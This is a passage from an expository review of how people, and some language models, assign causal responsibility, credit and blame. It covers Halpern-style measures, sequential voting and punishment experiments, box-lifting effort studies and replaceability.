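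Once the simulations exist, the scores take little computing. Scoring all 26 places with *The Economist*'s forecast takes about two million pairs of elections, and another state would add only 80,000. But people presumably imagine far fewer. In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, Rehder, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the model that starts from what happened and takes a limited number of random steps away from it. Stopping early keeps the alternatives close to the facts, so the model doesn't need a separate s. They taught 47 students how four hormones in mice affect each other and asked each one 56 questions. This version and the one with s fitted about equally well, and one or the other was the best fit for about 70% of the students. But no model reproduced the full range of answers.

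*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) also replaces the search for the fewest changes with an average, but it keeps more of Halpern's definition. In its example, a bank rejects every woman and checks credit scores only for men, so it rejects Alice, who also has bad credit. Changing only her gender wouldn't get her the loan, because the bank would then check her credit. Changing only her credit wouldn't either, because the bank would never look at it. But if we hold fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check, changing her gender gets her the loan. The facts held fixed are called a *witness*. The "hits" variable for Billy's stone played the same role.

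Halpern's definition requires only that *some* witness show the dependence. The new measure, Probabilistic Causal Impact, draws witnesses and sets of candidate causes at random. For each draw, it checks whether the outcome stays the same when the candidates are kept as they were and whether it changes when they are changed, then averages the results. More likely witnesses can be given more weight. Suppose one person drops a match beside a petrol pump and starts a fire, while another person's match sets fire to a passing squirrel, which runs to the pump and starts a fire there. Both people cause a fire, but the second can get a lower score.

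Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a candidate cause scores above zero exactly when it is an actual cause in Halpern's sense, so this measure doesn't need a separate test to exclude Billy. But the analyst has to supply a full probabilistic causal model, weights for the witnesses and candidate causes, probabilities for the alternative values and a rule for scoring the results. Chockler and Halpern's formula fixes how much each extra change lowers the score, but here the analyst decides which set sizes to consider, so two people who agree on the causal model can still get different scores.

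Sampling avoids checking every possible witness, but it can miss a rare one that matters, and in the worst case finding it takes as much work as a full search. In tests with an hour of computing on inexpensive hardware, the new measure could still be computed for problems too large for exact enumeration. It also agreed with actual causality in all ten checks on a small artificial model. Those checks compare one formal measure with another, so they don't test whether people would give the same scores.

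## Votes cast in turn and boxes lifted together: order, effort and replaceability

Besides ignoring how likely each alternative was, Chockler and Halpern's measure ignores how hard people tried and who would have stepped in if they had not acted. It also ignores the order of events unless the modeller adds variables for it. Economists and psychologists have tested whether these three factors affect people's judgments of responsibility.

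### The vote that settles the matter

In *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting* (Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy, 2014), 144 students in Zurich played a game in groups of six, each with three voters and three receivers. The voters voted in turn, in full view of the others, on how to share 30 points. They chose between a fair option that gave everyone 5 points and an unfair one that gave each voter 9 and each receiver 1. Two votes were enough to decide. One receiver, chosen at random, could then pay 1 point to take up to 7 points from the voters. Receivers made this choice in advance for every possible sequence of votes.

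If the causal model has one variable for each vote and no others, the order of voting doesn't affect degree of responsibility. When two of the three people vote for the unfair split, each of them is pivotal and has degree of responsibility 1. When all three do, one other vote would have to change before any given vote became pivotal, so each person has degree 1/2.

A modeller can include the order of the votes by adding variables that record which vote completed the majority, much as the "hits" variables recorded whose stone broke the bottle. An unfair vote cast after the result was settled is then not a cause, for the same reason that Billy's throw was not. Each of the two earlier votes has a degree of responsibility of 1, because we can hold fixed the fact that the third vote did not complete the majority.

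| Votes, in order | Degrees, order ignored | Degrees, order included | Mean punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair, unfair, unfair | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1, 0 | 1.50, 1.85, 0.86 |
| Unfair, unfair, fair | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1.86, 1.92, 0.26 |
| Unfair, fair, unfair | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1.68, 0.07, 2.39 |
| Fair, unfair, unfair | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.11, 1.83, 2.33 |
| Unfair, fair, fair | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1.33, 0.10, 0.08 |
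| Fair, unfair, fair | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.17, 1.43, 0.08 |
| Fair, fair, unfair | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.06, 0.03, 0.92 |

The first two rows favour the model that includes order. If order doesn't matter, a third unfair vote should halve the responsibility of the first two voters, but receivers punished them only slightly less. They punished the late voter about half as much as the other two, which is still well above zero.

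Neither model explains the next two rows, where both unfair votes were necessary but receivers punished the last voter more. Bartling and colleagues call the voter who completes the majority "pivotal", but both unfair voters are pivotal under the but-for test, so "deciding voter" is clearer. Over the four sequences in which the unfair split won, deciding voters lost an average of 2.12 points, compared with 1.72 for the other unfair voters who could still affect the result. About three-quarters of this gap comes from the two sequences in which the deciding vote came last. The last voter can guarantee the fair split by switching to it, whereas a second voter who switches leaves the decision to the third.

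The bottom three rows are the hardest for any measure of responsibility for an outcome to explain. The fair split won, so nobody was responsible for an unfair one, yet receivers still took about 1.4 points from a first or second voter who had voted for the unfair split. Most of the punishment seems to be for the vote itself.

The finding that people punish deciding voters more may not be reliable. *An Experimental Study on Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Decision-Making*, a 2023 thesis from Hamburg, failed to replicate it and found that punishment depended on how unkind the vote was. Team games provide some support for the leniency towards late actions. Gerstenberg and Lagnado reported in 2012 that the last player gets less credit or blame if the team's result is already settled, but only if that player knows it is.

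### Five voters, rewarded or punished

Bhatia and colleagues extended the game to five voters and five recipients, with three votes needed to decide. They also let some recipients reward voters. Thirty recipients could only punish, 30 could only reward and 30 could do both. For the punish-only and reward-only groups, the table shows the mean points for voters who chose the winning option.

| Order among those who chose the winning option | Punishment, unfair split won | Reward, fair split won |
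|---|---|---|
| First | 1.18 | 0.94 |
| Second | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Third (deciding voter) | 1.52 | 1.19 |
| Fourth | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Fifth | 0.52 | 0.53 |

The drop after the third voter may not be an effect of order, because 1/(k + 1), which ignores order, predicts much the same drop. There is a fourth unfair voter only when the vote is 4–1 or 5–0, and everyone on the winning side then has a lower degree than in a 3–2 vote. If we average the degrees over the 16 sequences in which the unfair split wins, each of the first three unfair voters gets 0.80, the fourth 0.47 and the fifth 0.33. The punishments fall in about the same proportion. The unanimous vote in Zurich is better evidence that order matters, because there we can compare early and late voters within a single result.

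The formula can't explain why the deciding voter stands out. Two measures from economics were better candidates, since both depend on the order of the votes. Bartling and Fischbacher's 2012 measure divides responsibility according to how much each vote raised the probability of the outcome. Florian Engl's measure uses the probability that the outcome would have been different if the person had voted the other way.

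We can work out the first of these from how often voters chose each option in the punishment sessions. Before anyone votes, the unfair split has about a 55% chance of winning. If the first three voters all choose it, the chance rises to 77%, then 89%, then 100%. The increases are 22, 12 and 11 points, so the first voter gets about half the responsibility and the third, deciding voter gets a quarter. If the deciding vote comes fifth, it breaks a tie, and that voter's share is about half. If punishment followed this measure, recipients would punish a deciding voter in fifth place about twice as much as one in third place, but the averages were 1.64 and 1.54.

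The simple fact of having voted for the unfair split explained more of the variation in punishment (18%) than Bartling and Fischbacher's measure (14%) or the two versions of Engl's (12% and 11%). When Bhatia and colleagues put all these factors into one regression, an unfair vote added 0.80 punishment points and being the deciding voter added another 0.60. Recipients who could both punish and reward did not treat the deciding voter differently.

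Few recipients behaved like the average. Of the 30 who could only punish, 15 hardly punished at all, 8 punished unfair votes more or less regardless of when they were cast, and 5 mainly punished voters who could still affect the result, especially the one who decided it. The remaining 2 mostly punished the first person to vote for the unfair split. Recipients who could only reward fell into groups similar to the first three. Punishing cost a point worth three euros, so some of the 15 who hardly punished may have blamed the voters, but not enough to pay for it.

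Voters seem to have expected the deciding vote to attract blame. In a separate choice made alone, 63 of the 90 voters preferred the unfair split both times. These 63 chose the unfair split in 65% of cases when they had the fifth vote and could break a tie, but in only 51% when they voted third, after two unfair votes. Third voters could still vote fair and hope that a later voter would cast the third unfair vote.

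### Strength, effort and force

A vote takes no effort, so these games can't show whether people give credit for trying. *BoxLifters*, a fictional game show, was designed to test this. Two contestants try to lift a box together. Each has a strength from 1 to 10, the most force they can produce, and an effort from 0% to 100%. Force is strength multiplied by effort, and the pair succeed if their combined force is at least the weight of the box. In each of the 55 situations, the contestants have the same strength, effort or force, so that the effects of the three can be separated.

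In four experiments with a total of 717 participants, a model combining how hard the contestants had tried with how hard they could have tried best described people's judgments. *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, by Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, describes this model and six simpler ones.

Suppose the box weighs 5, and A and B both have strength 5. A makes 20% effort and B makes 60%, so their combined force is 1 + 3 = 4 and they fail. The combined model works out their blame as follows:

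1. *Actual effort.* Blame is the effort the contestant held back, which is 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B.
2. *What each could have changed.* A could have saved the lift with at least 40% effort. Of the possible efforts above A's actual 20%, about 76% are high enough. B would have needed 80%, and about 53% of the efforts above B's actual 60% are high enough.
3. *The partner's chances.* Blame falls if the partner could easily have changed the result. For A we average 0.76 with 1 − 0.53, which gives 0.62. For B the same calculation gives 0.38.
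4. *Combination.* Averaging steps 1 and 3 gives 0.71 for A and 0.39 for B.

Under Chockler and Halpern's formula, A and B both have degree of responsibility 1, because either could have saved the lift alone by trying harder. The formula requires only that some greater level of effort would have been enough, while Step 2 counts how many such levels there are. This count resembles Halpern's suggestion for the voter who controlled a block of eight votes.

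The combined model correlated 0.92 with people's blame after failures and 0.90 with their credit after successes. People judged contestants about equally if they made equal effort, even if one was much stronger. If the contestants produced equal force, people gave more credit to the weaker one, who had tried harder, and more blame to the stronger one.

The result changes if people hand out bonuses instead of judging responsibility. In *People reward others based on their willingness to exert effort*, Xiang, Landy and colleagues asked 360 people to assign bonuses in the same kind of situation. Effort alone correlated 0.98 with the bonuses after failures and 0.97 after successes. This fits the earlier experiment with sweets, where participants often rewarded a good throw even though the team had lost.

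Skill matters too, but mainly for blame. Gerstenberg, Ejova and Lagnado, in *Blame the Skilled* (2011), showed 52 people pairs of darts players who won if at least one of them hit the centre. During practice, skilled players had hit it 15 times out of 20 and unskilled players 6 times. Skilled players got more blame for a loss (6.40 against 5.69 on a ten-point scale), but skill made no significant difference to credit for a win. Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest that people more readily imagine how a bad result could have been better than how a good one could have been worse.

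The darts game also included a direct test of the count of changes. A player who hits the centre has degree 1 if the partner misses and 1/2 if the partner hits it too. Participants gave the player a mean credit of 8.77 in the first case and 8.75 in the second. They knew that their ratings would change each player's own winnings, which may have led them to judge the players separately. That would also explain why the triangle game, where the team shared the reward, gave a different result.

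### Who else could have built the ship?

Sometimes a person's action is necessary, but someone else would have done the same thing if asked. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) invented a village where building a ship takes one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. Each trade also has some number of other members who could have helped. The ship always gets built, and participants rate from 0 to 100 how responsible the helpers are.

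To judge a carpenter, the model imagines that the carpenter had said no and the villagers had asked the other carpenters one by one. If there are n others and the i-th would have said yes with probability pᵢ, the chance of finding a replacement is

replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The higher this is, the less responsible the carpenter should seem. Wu and Gerstenberg ran three experiments with 100 participants each, half of whom judged gears in a machine instead of people.

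| What varied | Correlation with mean ratings, people | Correlation with mean ratings, gears |
|---|---|---|
| Number of replacements | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Number of replacements and how available each was | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| The same, and how available the contributor had been | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The models behind these correlations have parameters fitted to the ratings, including the probabilities of saying yes. Ratings in the first experiment fell with each extra replacement, and the first replacement lowered them most. Wu and Gerstenberg point out that Chockler and Halpern's measure predicts this pattern too. If all n replacements have to be unavailable before the carpenter is pivotal, the carpenter's degree of responsibility is 1/(n + 1).

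That prediction depends on the causal model. If we add variables for whether each replacement stepped in, we can hold them at their actual value of "no", just as we held fixed the fact that Billy's stone didn't hit. The original definition counts this as no change, so the carpenter has degree 1 however many others were free. Even the 1/(n + 1) version predicts too large an effect. With three spare carpenters it gives 1/4, but the line that best fits the ratings starts at 88 and can't go below about 60.

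The second experiment separates replaceability from the number of possible replacements. Some craftspeople were busy and so less likely to be able to help. Counting changes gives a contributor with four possible replacements a degree of responsibility of 1/5, whether those replacements are busy or free. Participants gave a mean rating of 69.5 when all four were busy and 63.3 when all four were free. The model fit best when busy people had a 25% chance of saying yes and free people had a 75% chance. Replaceability, the chance that at least one of the four would say yes, is 1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.68 if all are busy and 1 − 0.25⁴ = 0.996 if all are free. The fitted line gives ratings of about 68 and 64.

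The effect is real but small, and not everyone shows it. Of the 50 people who judged craftspeople in this experiment, 17 were best fit by a model that gives every contributor the same responsibility. One participant in the gear version explained that all the gears worked, so all were equally responsible.

The third experiment tested whether it matters how likely the contributor was to help. According to an older theory, *counterfactual potency*, credit should depend on the chance that the person would not have acted, multiplied by the chance that the outcome would then have failed. A busy carpenter who helps anyway should therefore get more credit than one who was always going to help. Work on normality suggests the same, because when an outcome needs several events, people usually pick the unlikely one as the cause.

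Participants' judgments matched neither prediction. They gave sturdy gears much more responsibility than brittle ones. They also gave available craftspeople more than busy ones, but that difference was too uncertain to count as an effect. In their comments, some participants said that a busy carpenter would have less energy for the ship, and others that a sturdy gear would support the machine for longer. These comments suggest that participants used availability as a clue to the quality of the work, an inference the model leaves out.

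The outcomes in these examples were all good, but "If I don't do it, someone else will" is more familiar as an excuse for doing harm. Wu and Gerstenberg expect replaceability to lower blame in the same way. Bartling and colleagues describe an experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech in which people chose between receiving ten euros and saving a mouse's life. In one version, eight people chose at the same time, and all eight mice died if even one person took the money. Many more mice died in that version than when each person decided whether one mouse would live. The eight were in much the same position as the marksmen with ten live rounds, and many seem to have accepted the excuse for themselves, though the experiment did not test whether anyone else would accept it.

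### What language models reward

Companies have begun to use AI systems to help assess staff, so it matters whether these systems judge teamwork as people do. In a 2025 study, Xiang and colleagues gave the 55 box-lifting situations, written out as text, to three of OpenAI's language models: GPT-4o-mini (July 2024 version), GPT-4o (November 2024) and GPT-4 (a preview from January 2024). Each model gave every contestant a score from 0 to 10. The researchers averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it, and compared the results with people's ratings and with the seven models of judgment.

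The contrast is clearest in the matched pairs:

| The contestants had equal | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | More credit and less blame for the one who tried harder | The same |
| Effort | About equal | More credit for the stronger, more blame for the weaker |
| Force | More credit for the weaker, more blame for the stronger | About equal |

GPT-4's scores follow force, meaning how much each contestant lifted. If two colleagues both do everything they can and the project fails, people blame them about equally, but GPT-4 puts more blame on the less able one. All three language models also based bonuses mainly on force, whereas people based them on effort.

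Xiang and colleagues conclude that force describes the language models best overall, but this holds more clearly for failures than for successes. The table gives the correlations for responsibility. "Possible effort" is the model from step 3 above, based on what both contestants could have done.

| Language model | Force (failure, success) | Possible effort (failure, success) | People's ratings (failure, success) |
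|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.35, 0.80 | −0.33, 0.79 | −0.11, 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70, 0.58 | −0.04, 0.72 | 0.20, 0.79 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71, 0.82 | 0.10, 0.80 | 0.46, 0.90 |

After successes, possible effort fits GPT-4o's scores better than force does, and fits the other two models' scores almost as well as force does. All three language models' scores also agree closely with people's after successes. After failures, possible effort explains almost nothing about the models' scores, which agree much less with people's.

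In *Actual or counterfactual?*, the same team, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, then repeated the responsibility test with ten language models, adding GPT-3.5, four of Meta's Llama models and two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. All ten models' judgments about successes matched people's fairly well. For failures, the larger models in each family came closer to people's judgments, but the force model was still the best fit for all except GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Qwen model tended to put more blame on the contestant who had lifted *more*, and their judgments had correlations of −0.38 and −0.78 with the force model.

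Neither study explains why failures are harder. The language models may be worse at working out how a failed lift could have succeeded, or they may work it out and give it little weight. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, several generations behind those of late 2026, so the results may not apply to current systems.
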